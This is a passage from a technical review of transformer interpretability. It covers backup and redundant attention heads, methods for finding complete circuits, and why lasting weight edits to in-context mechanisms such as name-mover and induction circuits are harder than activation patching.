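Rushing and Nanda also note that the argument can fail on a narrow task or with an unsuitable kind of ablation. Later components may then make up for all of the loss or more, so that an important head looks useless or harmful. If repair is much stronger for some heads than for others, it can also change which borderline heads are included in the circuit. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising, so a 26-head circuit chosen by noising would leave out at least one of them.

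The argument also works better for primary heads than for backups, because a primary head can lose most of its score and still stand out, while a dormant backup has almost no score to begin with. Parallel heads can all score near zero when any one of them is enough, as most of the second-layer heads did in the image-labelling model. An explanation of the model's ordinary answer may be able to leave such heads out, but an edit meant to change that answer must account for them because they can still produce the old one.

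## Methods for finding the whole redundant set

Changing an in-context mechanism requires a list of every head that can produce the old answer, including heads that contribute almost nothing in the intact model. Testing every combination of heads would give that list, but the number of combinations grows too quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the known group of name movers and backups has eleven heads. Practical methods test a tiny fraction of the combinations, and the kind of head a method misses depends on which combinations it tests.

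### What counts as complete

Wang and colleagues, who described the name-mover circuit, call a circuit complete if it responds like the full model when someone removes any part of it. For a set K of heads within the circuit,

incompleteness = | score of the circuit without K − score of the full model without K |.

A circuit that leaves out the backup heads matches the model as long as no heads are removed. Removing the name movers from both ruins the circuit but hardly affects the model, because the backups take over. The removed set can be any subset of the circuit's heads, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check only a sample.

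Chen and colleagues use a measure from earlier work that takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check how much of the ability is left. Their own analysis of gates implies that an incomplete circuit can pass this test. To stop the task, the removed set must contain every connection of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one connection of each AND gate. Copying a token takes a previous-token head and then an induction head, so the two steps form an AND gate. A set containing all the previous-token heads and no induction heads would therefore pass, but it would not help someone who needed to find the induction heads to change what they copy.

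Running a circuit by itself does not show that it is complete either. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam) found that Llama 3 models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for the same task.

### Conditional co-ablation

The most direct search for backups starts from heads that the researcher already knows about. In conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, these heads are the primary set. The researcher ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set also ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

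growth of head u = E(effect of u with the primary set removed) − E(effect of u in the intact model).

The effect of u is the list of changes in all the logits when u is ablated. E is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts. If an ablation lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 1, then E is 0.25 when the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 when the probability is 99%. If it lowers every logit by the same amount, E is zero, as it should be, because the output probabilities stay the same. Computing E does not require knowing the right answer.

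A dormant backup therefore ranks high, while irrelevant heads and heads that matter equally in both states have zero growth.

The compute required rises linearly with the number of heads. In GPT-2 small, 141 candidate heads remain once the three name movers form the primary set. Each candidate needs two ablation runs, and one more run ablates only the primary set, for a total of 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the run without ablation. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

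Removing the whole primary set at once also reveals backups that no test of pairs could find. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit only when name movers A and B are both missing. Ablating the head together with A shows no extra damage, and neither does ablating it together with B. The extra damage appears only when all three are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that, for a primary set of A and B,

effect of u with both removed = effect of u alone + interaction with A + interaction with B + three-way interaction.

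With a larger primary set, the sum also includes every higher-order interaction between u and the removed heads. Measuring this total takes one extra ablation per candidate, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel out. The higher-order interactions add little on the name task, where summing only the pairwise ones took 567 runs and separated the known backups from other heads almost as well as the total did.

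The formula makes the method misrank some heads and miss others. It squares the changes, so a head that does more harm after the removal ranks as high as one that gives more help. A suppressor that weakens after the removal has a smaller effect than before, so it ranks low even though it contributes to self-repair. Most importantly for in-context circuits, growth does not detect pure parallel redundancy. If heads P and Q each add 2 to the logit difference, ablating Q lowers it by 2 whether or not P is present, so Q's growth is zero apart from the responses of later components.

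### How well the ranking works

On the name task, ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above another head with probability 0.941 (the area under the curve, where chance is 0.5). The best existing attribution method that Gong and colleagues applied to the intact model reached 0.665. When they removed the matched control sets described earlier instead of the name movers, the area under the curve for growth fell to about 0.40.

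The known backups were originally identified by knocking out the same name movers, so Gong and colleagues repeated the test on the five likely backups they had found using only the intact model. Growth scored 0.983, and the effect of ablating each head alone scored 0.444.

A ranking with a high area under the curve can still have errors at the top, where a researcher would look first. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, and the top 20 contained about six. The other four heads in the top eight are not necessarily mistakes, since the published list of backups is probably incomplete.

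The table compares ways of choosing eight heads. Co-activation is how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with the size of the name movers' output. The cost of freezing has the same meaning as in the earlier test of the backups. To measure incompleteness, Gong and colleagues kept only a circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the effect with that of removing them from the full model. The circuit without backups scored 0.47.

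| How the eight heads were chosen | Area under the curve | Known backups among them | Cost of freezing | Incompleteness with them added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.941 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Growth as a ratio | 0.984 | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Effect after removal only | 0.758 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Co-activation | 0.93 | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| At random | – | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Known backups (published circuit) | – | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

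Growth halved the incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. But the lowest value, 0.18, came from a set that contains one known backup and whose response to the damage hardly matters. A low score is weak evidence that a search has found the right heads, because the measure compares two numbers for a single knockout and many sets of heads can bring them closer together.

Gong and colleagues also compared removing the name movers and the top eight heads with removing the name movers and the known backups. They describe the match as close, but the logit differences were an average of 0.99 apart per prompt, compared with 1.24 for random heads, and the intact model's logit difference is only 2.57. The full output distributions matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

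Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured repair by freezing single heads. The correlation between growth and this repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests but weak on average (+0.123). It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. A high rank is a reason to test a head, but it is a weak predictor of how much that head repairs.

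They then tested induction in eight other models from six families, removing the four strongest induction heads in each along with the ten heads that had the most growth. This impaired copying 1.9 to 22 times as much as removing the same four heads with ten random ones. Using the next-strongest induction heads instead of the growth heads did more damage in three of the eight models. The average also depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where growth scored 22.5 and the next induction heads 3.7. Across the other five families, the next induction heads scored slightly higher on average, at 3.8 versus 3.6.

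Parallel redundancy may explain why such a simple rule does so well. Induction heads that all work in the intact model need not contribute more when others are removed, but they can still be identified by their attention patterns. The test also measures total damage, so heads that mattered all along count as much as heads that took over.

Someone has to supply the primary set, and mistakes in it make the results worse. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the area under the curve to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Supplying only one of the name movers still gave 0.94, so starting with too few heads is safer than starting with too many.

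### Removing more heads and searching again

Once a search has found some backups, the researcher can add them to the primary set and search again. The effects measured in the intact model do not change, so each further round takes about half as much computation as the first. Gong and colleagues note this saving, although their experiments stop after one round. A second round would probably find more backups, because half of the logit difference remained after they removed all eleven known heads.

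Errors accumulate in such a search because every unrelated head that enters the primary set worsens the next ranking. It therefore makes sense to add only heads that have passed a separate test, such as freezing. Each round also moves the model further from its normal states, so later rounds need random controls. The Llama-3-8B experiment that removed successive layers had no such controls.

Another approach is to remove components in groups from the start. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tried patching fixed blocks of components and then searching within the blocks that had the largest effects. This works when the components' effects are roughly additive. If two heads in different blocks can each supply the answer, patching either block alone has no effect, and the search misses both heads.

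Another method is to patch many random subsets of components. A component's score is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that do not. Unlike ablating one component at a time, this can detect redundancy, but the signal is weak. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, and each subset includes any given head with probability p. Patching the first head then matters only when the subset also contains the second, so its score is p times the effect of patching both. At p = 0.1, each head scores a tenth of that joint effect. With four interchangeable heads, each scores p³, or 0.001, of the joint effect. Raising p makes redundant heads easier to detect but damages more of the model in each run.

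### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues run an existing search method twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and combine the two circuits, so they don't have to choose a primary set. Each circuit supplies the connections that the other misses. This takes only about twice as much computation as the original search.

The two searches must be equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, an ADDER connection can appear in only one circuit, and the method then mislabels it as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues introduced a misalignment score to detect this.

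Denoising also has difficulty with backup heads because it restores the output that a head had in the intact run. If the name movers were suppressing a backup head in that run, the head wrote little, so restoring its output restores little of the answer. Denoising should therefore work best on parallel heads, which write the answer in every ordinary run. It complements conditional co-ablation, which works better on backup heads than on parallel heads.

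### Gradient methods that correct for repair

Testing components one by one is feasible for heads but not for neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

The gradient estimate can fail when later components compensate. Suppose a head raises the answer's score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by a quarter, the estimated total effect is zero and the head appears irrelevant.

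Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream at a time, which has the same effect on the gradient as freezing that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer is the one that compensates, its compensation and the direct effect no longer cancel. This requires one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three important neurons that the plain method had badly underrated, two of which had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. Averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit, because the cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

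GradDrop corrects the estimate of a single-component patch, but that patch can itself hide redundancy. On the name task, GradDrop scored 0.665 when run on the intact model, and its top eight heads included no known backup. Gong and colleagues then ran it with and without the name movers and subtracted one score from the other, which raised the figure to 0.938. Comparing the two states therefore matters more than how effects are measured. In GPT-2 small, the two-state version needs about two dozen backward passes instead of 283 forward runs, but it requires a score for the right answer.

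Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found another kind of compensation, which takes place inside a single head. A head's attention weights always add up to one. If it attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, blocking one of them moves its attention to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient reflects this. With s_j as the attention weight on token j, and g_j as the answer's sensitivity to that weight, the gradient for the attention score that determines s_j is

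s_j · (sum over k of s_k · (g_j − g_k)).

When the tokens that receive attention are equally useful, every difference is zero or has a tiny weight, so the gradient almost vanishes. This could easily happen with a few-shot prompt that repeats the same label.

Their method changes the backward pass in three ways. It recomputes the attention weights with a flatter softmax, so that tokens carrying different information also count. It holds the normalisation factors fixed. It also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because ordinary gradients count that input twice. Gradients computed with the flatter softmax approximated the effect of ablating the two largest attention scores together better than ordinary gradients did.

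The method averaged 2.13 on a benchmark of circuit-finding methods covering four models, compared with 1.56 for the best alternative tested on every task. The score measures how well circuits of different sizes perform alone. A score above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model, which is possible only if they leave out components that oppose the answer. A high score therefore depends more on separating helpful heads from harmful ones than on finding every spare.

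The attention correction, a flatter softmax, may also account for little of that gain. When Edin and colleagues scored input words instead of connections and dropped one correction at a time, dropping this one usually mattered much less than dropping either of the others. They acknowledge that the method assumes a perturbation affects all the interacting attention scores together, which is not always true. The method also never removes other heads, so a perfectly dormant backup head still has a zero gradient.

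### Proposing heads by co-activation

If redundant heads are active on the same inputs, a researcher might find them as a group without specifying a task. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded each head's largest attention weight on each of 2,000 inputs and marked it as above or below that head's median. A statistical model estimated which heads tend to be high together, and a clustering algorithm divided them into groups. In what Xu calls a closure test, Xu ablated one group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

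The groups passed all four tests in two ordinary models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, although one pass was weak. In OLMo 1B, ablating a group of ten early heads reduced accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%. The fifth test used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Its heads formed a group far more clearly than expected by chance, but ablating them lowered the loss, so heads that are active together need not be doing useful work together.

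Removing nine heads from Pythia 1B lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as evidence of hidden redundancy, arguing that later layers rebuilt most of the output. More likely, the other logits that matter fell almost as far, and a fall shared by all the logits does not change the output. The loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the right token's logit, so the first term must have fallen by about 2.95. Accuracy did drop from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but the result is not evidence of repair. The result also weakens the case for Xu's advice to treat the right token's logit as the main indicator.

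Passing the test shows that a group of heads matters, but it doesn't show that the group is complete. Xu comes closest to testing completeness in the first layer of OLMo 1B, where removing five of the 16 heads did as much damage as removing all 16. But these heads attend mainly to the current token and are not induction heads, and the model got only 1% of the copying prompts right before any heads were removed. The method is also not fully automatic, because Xu used known head types to choose the number of clusters and the group to test.

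### A protocol for an induction circuit

These methods miss different heads, so a careful search would combine them. The following protocol searches for every head that performs the final copying step in Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads. It leaves the previous-token heads intact because removing them would stop the copying and hide any remaining induction heads. Finding the previous-token heads requires a separate search.

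1. Use sequences of random tokens that repeat once, with separate sequences for choosing heads, ranking them and testing the result. Gong and colleagues used 32, 16 and 64. Score the right token's logit minus the average logit, because accuracy and loss can hide the first few removals, and a raw logit can fall without changing the output.
2. Measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, relative to an even spread over the prompt. Take the top four heads as the primary set.
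3. Rank the other 124 heads by growth, which takes 249 runs. This is the search for backups.
4. Search for parallel heads by lowering the attention threshold. In the earlier work on induction circuits, Xu found that a cut-off of 50 times an even spread gave three heads in Pythia 1B, while 30 times gave six and a slightly larger effect. A cut-off of twice an even spread was above the noise level in every model tested and kept 21% to 38% of heads, few enough to test.
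5. Run the model on sequences that do not repeat, and patch in each candidate's output from a repeating sequence. A head that can copy alone should raise the right token's score.
6. Remove the primary set and freeze the high-growth candidates. Ablate the parallel candidates together. Compare each result with at least five random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer, and check the loss on ordinary text.
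7. Add the heads that pass to the primary set and repeat from step 3, until no new group does more damage than the random sets.

Several results together would justify calling the final set complete for this step. With the set removed and the previous-token heads still working, the model should predict repeated tokens no better than unrepeated ones. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers should leave most of the copying intact, and removing the final set should only slightly worsen predictions on ordinary text. None of the remaining heads should still write towards the right token, since a suppressor could otherwise cancel a surviving copier and make the ability look absent. With all the other induction candidates mean-ablated, removing some of the set's members should have the same effect as removing them from the full model.

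The search should find the same heads when it starts from a different primary set, when it uses mean or resample ablation, and when the repeated text is natural language. The random-subset test of Kramár and colleagues can add a statistical upper bound on the effect of any single untested head. The repeated rounds are still necessary because this bound does not rule out several spare heads that compensate for one another.

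The eleven known name movers and backups fail the first of these requirements because the model still gets 71% of prompts right without them. The 30-head community that Wang found in GPT-2 small mixes heads from different steps, so it could pass a removal test even if it leaves out some of the heads that copy.

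## What a lasting edit must do that a patch need not

Someone who has found every head that can produce the old answer still has to make those heads produce a new one. Swapping a few outputs by patching often changes a model's answer, which suggests that this is possible. But in patching, the experimenter chooses which outputs to swap, and a second run of the model supplies the replacements. A weight edit has to change the answer without either.

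A patch copies a head's output from a donor run into another run, and the change lasts only until that second run ends. The donor run has already computed a suitable value, and the experimenter has decided where to insert it.

Unlike a patch, a weight edit changes the matrices from which the head computes its output. The head must then produce the right value without a donor activation, at every position in every prompt, and keep its old output wherever that was correct. An experimenter can also patch heads in several layers at once, which stops the later patched heads from responding to the earlier ones, but after a weight edit every unedited head can still respond.

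### What one patching experiment establishes

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* shows how much help a patch gets. The circuit for its ABA and ABB patterns has three stages. Abstraction heads at the last token of each example encode which tokens play the same role. Symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads at the same position turn that role into a token.

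The zero-example patches described earlier left out the abstraction heads, because those heads write at positions that a prompt without examples doesn't have. Another experiment patched all three stages into prompts with one example. The donor prompt had ten examples, the last of which was the target's only example. The patch replaced the abstraction heads' outputs at the end of that example and the outputs of the other two stages' heads at the end of the prompt, and the rest of the model ran as usual. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Patching the same number of random heads lowered it to 9%.

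A second control used donors with the same rule but entirely different tokens. In Gemma, patching only the symbolic induction heads gave 71% accuracy with matched donors and 54% with the different-token donors. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 83% with both. So the heads' outputs encode the rule in a form that depends partly on the specific tokens in Gemma, but hardly at all in Llama.

These results show that the patched outputs are enough to make the model follow the rule, but not that an edited head could compute them. Patching only the retrieval heads raised accuracy to 67%, probably because their donor outputs already indicated the right token for that query. Some of the 88% may therefore come from answers already computed in the donor run.

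The patches also had little to overcome. The target's one example followed the donor's rule, and the zero-example prompts had no examples, so nothing in the prompt supported the other rule. But retargeting has to overcome heads that still write the old answer.

### A retargeting example with invented numbers

Suppose an editor wants a model to answer "John" where it now answers "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so the edit succeeds if the score becomes negative. The numbers in this example are invented.

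A primary head P adds 3 to the score by copying "Mary", and a second head Q in the same layer adds 2 in the same way. Let w be their combined contribution, normally 5. Two later heads respond to it:

- A backup head B adds 1 − 0.2w, which is normally 0.
- A suppressor S adds −0.3w, which is normally −1.5.

The responses are straight lines because Ahmad and colleagues found that later components respond roughly in proportion to a change within the natural range. The total is

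logit difference = w + (1 − 0.2w) − 0.3w = 1 + 0.5w,

or 3.5 before any edit. Assume that the editor can edit a head perfectly, so that it supports "John" exactly as strongly as it used to support "Mary".

| | Before | P edited | P and Q edited | Shared signal edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary head P | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Second copy Q | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Backup B | 0 | +1.2 | +2 | 0 |
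| Suppressor S | −1.5 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Logit difference | +3.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

Editing P changes its contribution by 6. A patch of P with B and S frozen would lower the score to −2.5. When B and S can respond to the edit, the score is +0.5 and the model still answers "Mary".

Editing both copies makes the model answer "John", but with less than half the original margin. B now adds 2 for "Mary", and S suppresses "John" because P and Q copy that name.

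In the last column, the editor changes a signal that P, Q and B all use to determine which name to copy. B now favours "John" too, but adds nothing because P and Q are copying that name at full strength. S opposes "John" just as it used to oppose "Mary", and the result is the original with the two names swapped.

### Where the difficulties come from

The difference between the second and third columns is the effect of missing a copy. Even the third column holds only if P and Q do the copying on every prompt. Suppose that on another kind of sentence P adds 1, Q adds nothing and a third head R, which affects B and S in the same way, adds 4. Editing P and Q perfectly then gives w = −1 + 4 = 3 and a score of 2.5, so the model answers "Mary". An experimenter can patch different heads for each prompt, but a weight edit changes the same heads for all of them. If most sentences rely on P and Q, an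 average over prompts can hide the failures.

An editor who can't find Q might try to make P write more strongly, but B and S cancel half of every change in w. With Q intact, P would have to contribute −4 to bring the score to zero, and −11 to reach −3.5, which is almost four times its original strength. The straight-line responses may not hold that far outside the natural range, so this estimate is unreliable.

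The remaining difficulty is that a lasting edit can damage other tasks. Wang found that a group of heads opposed the right answer on a number task but supported it on antonyms. In the name example, an edit that made P copy the repeated name everywhere would also affect text in which the other name is correct. The edit can avoid this only if the head's input contains a feature that distinguishes the prompts the editor wants to change, and the head's weights respond to that feature. In a patching experiment, the experimenter makes that distinction by choosing which runs to patch.

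### Choosing where to edit

The last column of the table suggests editing upstream of all the copies. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) tested one such location in GPT-2 small, the residual stream at the last token after layer 8. By that point, the S-inhibition heads have written a signal for which of the two name positions to avoid, but the name movers have not yet read it.

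They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in a model's activations so that patching along it has a desired effect on the output. They patched along one trained direction, using activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. This reduced the logit difference by 141% on average and made the model choose the wrong name 75% of the time. (A reduction of more than 100% means that the average favours the wrong name.) Patching along the direction to which the three name movers' attention is most sensitive gave 112% and 45%. They suggest that the trained direction does better because it also affects other later heads, including the backups. If so, one change redirects both the primary and the backup heads.

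Making this change permanent is harder, because no single weight matrix controls the residual stream. An editor could change the S-inhibition heads, which write the signal, but there are four of them, so the editor would again have to deal with several copies, one step earlier in the circuit. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, found that the signal was spread even more widely. They trained a direction in the output of each layer 8 head separately, and patching along it never changed the answer to the intended name. With the two most important heads together, patching did so less than 20% of the time. These figures suggest that editing one head would be insufficient, although a single head may still contribute by shifting the score without changing the answer.

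The editor could instead change how every later head reads the signal, or insert a new component that reverses it in the residual stream. Such a component would act on all text, including contexts where the same direction may encode something else. The edit would not affect any head that gets its information by another route.

Editing downstream, after all the copies have written, avoids both problems. By the end of the last layer, their contributions have merged and no later head can respond to the edit. But the residual stream already favors a particular name, and the edit has to supply the other one. In the example, subtracting 7 from the score for "Mary" over "John" gives −3.5, but the same edit does nothing useful in a sentence about Alice and Bob. Swapping the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John" would also give −3.5, but it would swap the two names in everything the model writes.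 The upstream signal is easier to specify because it distinguishes only two positions, whatever the names are.

An inserted function vector acts at a point between these extremes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* built one from 29 heads and inserted it at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at the last token of prompts without examples. With the vector multiplied by 25, accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%.

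Zeroing the seven symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA and left it unchanged at about 89% on ABB. The vector therefore replaces most of what these heads contribute, and it matters less how many heads share that role. The vector still depends on the retrieval heads. Zeroing nine of them lowered accuracy to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB.

Accuracy on ABA also depended on the vector's strength. It was 2% with the vector unscaled, 55% with it multiplied by 10 and 22% with it multiplied by 100. Gemma 2 normalises attention outputs before adding them to the residual stream, but the inserted vector skips that step, so the best factor does not measure how far the vector exceeds its natural size.

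An editor could make the insertion permanent by adding the vector to a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. The model would then receive the ABA signal at every token of every prompt, including prompts whose examples follow ABB. To restrict the signal to the right prompts, the edited model would have to identify them itself, which the experimenter had done by hand.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

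A trained direction can also change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that stores a number x as (x, 0, x) and computes its output, x, as twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two values instead gives (3, 2, 1), because the difference in the disconnected first value activates the dormant second one. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5.

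Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 plays little part in the name task, yet patching along a trained direction among its neurons reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the trained direction that does not affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A comparable test on the residual-stream direction hardly weakened that direction's effect. They call the MLP result an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to locate information that the model does not use there.

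Wu and colleagues reject the term and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They apply the same test to the tiny network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove the part that the output weights ignore, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so a good explanation fails the test. They also point out that the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, and that a supporting experiment on factual recall trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts.

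The output is 1.8 only if the remaining direction is left shorter than one unit. Makelov and colleagues define patching with unit-length directions, and at that length the output is 5 again. But the misleading mixture also gives 5 when treated this way, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same one, so the tiny network cannot show whether the test works. The GPT-2 measurements are better evidence. Part of an MLP has a 46.7% effect there even though the MLP's total effect is slightly negative, which requires either a dormant pathway or two parts that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation possible but less likely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later co-authored the published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

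Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of a state can have more effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part exceeds the whole exactly when the rest pushes the answer the other way. By this approximation, the rest of the layer 8 MLP would have an effect of about −55%. The trained residual-stream direction exceeds the whole by less, with an effect of 141% against 124% for the whole stream. They found that this excess comes largely from training directions to maximise their effect, and that training them to match a target effect removes most of it. They recommend comparing every trained patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place.

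It is less clear how often trained patches use hidden pathways in real models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push a model into states outside its natural range, where hidden pathways could become active. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models by planting pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts. On a pronoun task, when the planted pathways showed up as unusual activity in single neurons, 81 to 100% of the successful patches found by distributed alignment search relied mainly on those pathways.

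In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen kept the search from using the direction that normally carries the signal. Their method often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. Trained patches exploit hidden pathways when these are available, but there is little evidence that they often do so in ordinary use.

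An edit that uses a dormant pathway is not necessarily flawed, because its purpose is to change the model. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction in an MLP closely corresponds to a rank-one weight edit, which adds a column vector times a row vector to a matrix. When they converted patches that changed facts in GPT-2 XL into such edits, the model's predictions hardly differed, even though the edits applied to every token and the patches to only one. This could also explain why earlier researchers managed to edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor has found the original mechanism.

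An edit that opens a new pathway also leaves the old heads in place. Suppose the new pathway subtracts 4 from the score for "Mary" after all the other heads have responded. This lowers a score of 3.5 to −0.5, but on a prompt where the old heads produce a score of 5, it lowers the score only to 1, and the model still answers "Mary".

### One weight change for every query

The most ambitious lasting edit would replace the examples in a prompt altogether, so that the model performed the task without them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive the weight change this requires. Consider one attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. For a given query, let a be the attention output without the context and a + δ the output with it. A change M to the weights reproduces the effect of the context if

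(W + M) · a = W · (a + δ), or M · a = W · δ.

The smallest such change is

M = (W · δ) · aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

which has rank one and leaves the matrix's effect on every vector perpendicular to a as it was. For models with several layers and residual connections, they derive similar changes to the weights and biases. In a ten-layer transformer, the edited model without the context matched the original model with it to within about one part in a million.

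But both a and δ depend on the query, so the exact change does too. A single matrix M generally cannot satisfy the equation for every query. Suppose three queries give attention outputs of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). What M adds on the third query must equal the sum of what it adds on the first two. If the context should add 2 to some neuron's input on each of the first two queries but only 1 on the third, no fixed M will work.

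Dherin and colleagues say their result suggests that a fixed change cannot, in general, represent a context exactly, but they do not prove this. The softmax in attention is one source of the difficulty. Without it, the context's contribution to the attention output would be a fixed matrix multiplied by the query vector, which a permanent term in the attention layer could supply.

A fixed change can still be a good approximation. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to 100 sample queries, then found the single matrix, which they call a thought patch, that best reproduced their effects. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, a patch built from few sample queries fitted those queries but did poorly on others. With more sample queries, the gap narrowed and the patched model's outputs approached those of the model with the context. A language model could tolerate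 some error, since the right token only has to rank first. However, linear regression in one layer is a much easier case, with no backup heads or suppressors in later layers to respond to the change.

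## Experiments with lasting changes to in-context mechanisms

Several groups have made lasting changes to how language models use their prompts, either by editing weights or by changing the training objective. Some of these changes worked well and others hardly took effect. Few of the experiments measured redundancy, though, so backup heads may not be the reason some edits failed, and they may not have been present where other edits succeeded.

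### Writing a new behaviour into an attention head

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin edited attention one channel at a time, in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. A channel is one of the 64 numbers in a head's averaged value vector, along with the column of W_O that this number multiplies. It adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by that number.

Oskin first amplified existing channels and checked whether the tokens they promote moved as expected. The tokens did so in 88 to 91% of trials, compared with 93 to 94% for MLP neurons, but moved only about a quarter as far as they did with the neurons. A channel's number can be negative, so amplifying it can lower the tokens it would otherwise raise. When Oskin ignored the sign, the success rate fell to chance. This is an easy test because it only strengthens what the head already does.

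It was harder to install a new behaviour of the form "after A, say B", where A and B were common tokens picked at random. Oskin took a component that was barely active on ordinary text and set its reading weights to match the layer's average input when A is the current token. He then set its output column to the direction that raises the logit of B. An edit succeeded if B entered the top ten predictions after A, B did not rise elsewhere, and loss on held-out text increased by less than 10%. By this standard, 32% of neuron edits succeeded, but only 10% of channel edits did.

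The side effects differed even more. A single neuron could bring B from 578th place to first while raising the loss by 0.25%. A channel needed eight times the strength to bring B to first place, and it raised the loss by about 10%. It also lowered B from 826th to 1,142nd place in text without A.

Oskin attributes the difference to dilution. A neuron reads only the current position, but a channel averages values over every position its head attends to. If an edited channel has a value of 1 at A and 0 everywhere else, and the head gives A 30% of its attention, only 0.3 reaches the output, which weakens the edit where it should act. In the real model, the edited channels averaged +0.38 when A was the current token and −0.06 when A was absent, about a third of the contrast that a neuron provides.

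The choice of head mattered for the same reason. In a separate set of trials, using the quietest channel in a layer succeeded 1% of the time. Choosing the head that most sharply picked up A raised the signal fivefold, from 0.30 to 1.53, and the success rate to 8%.

Dilution can look like self-repair because both make the answer change less than the editor intended. But dilution happens inside the edited head, before it writes its output, while self-repair happens in later components. Freezing every later component would remove self-repair and leave dilution unchanged. Oskin measured the weak signal inside the head, so later layers cannot have caused it. They may still have contributed to the low success rate, because the attention experiments did not freeze them.

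Another experiment in the same paper added directions to the residual stream and measured the resulting change in later layers. One layer later, the change had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the added direction. After nine layers the similarity was 0.25, so most of the change was by then the model's response to the edit. This response could include self-repair, but cosine similarity alone cannot show whether later layers cancelled the added direction or wrote other things alongside it.

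Oskin tested for alternative routes in one case. Adding a direction at layer 8 activated an existing neuron in layer 10, which promoted its usual token. Across twelve such neurons, the addition lost 86% of its effect when the neuron was ablated, so other components supplied little of the effect even when the neuron was missing. However, the additions were temporary, and the neurons were not part of a known in-context circuit.

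### Editing where the head looks

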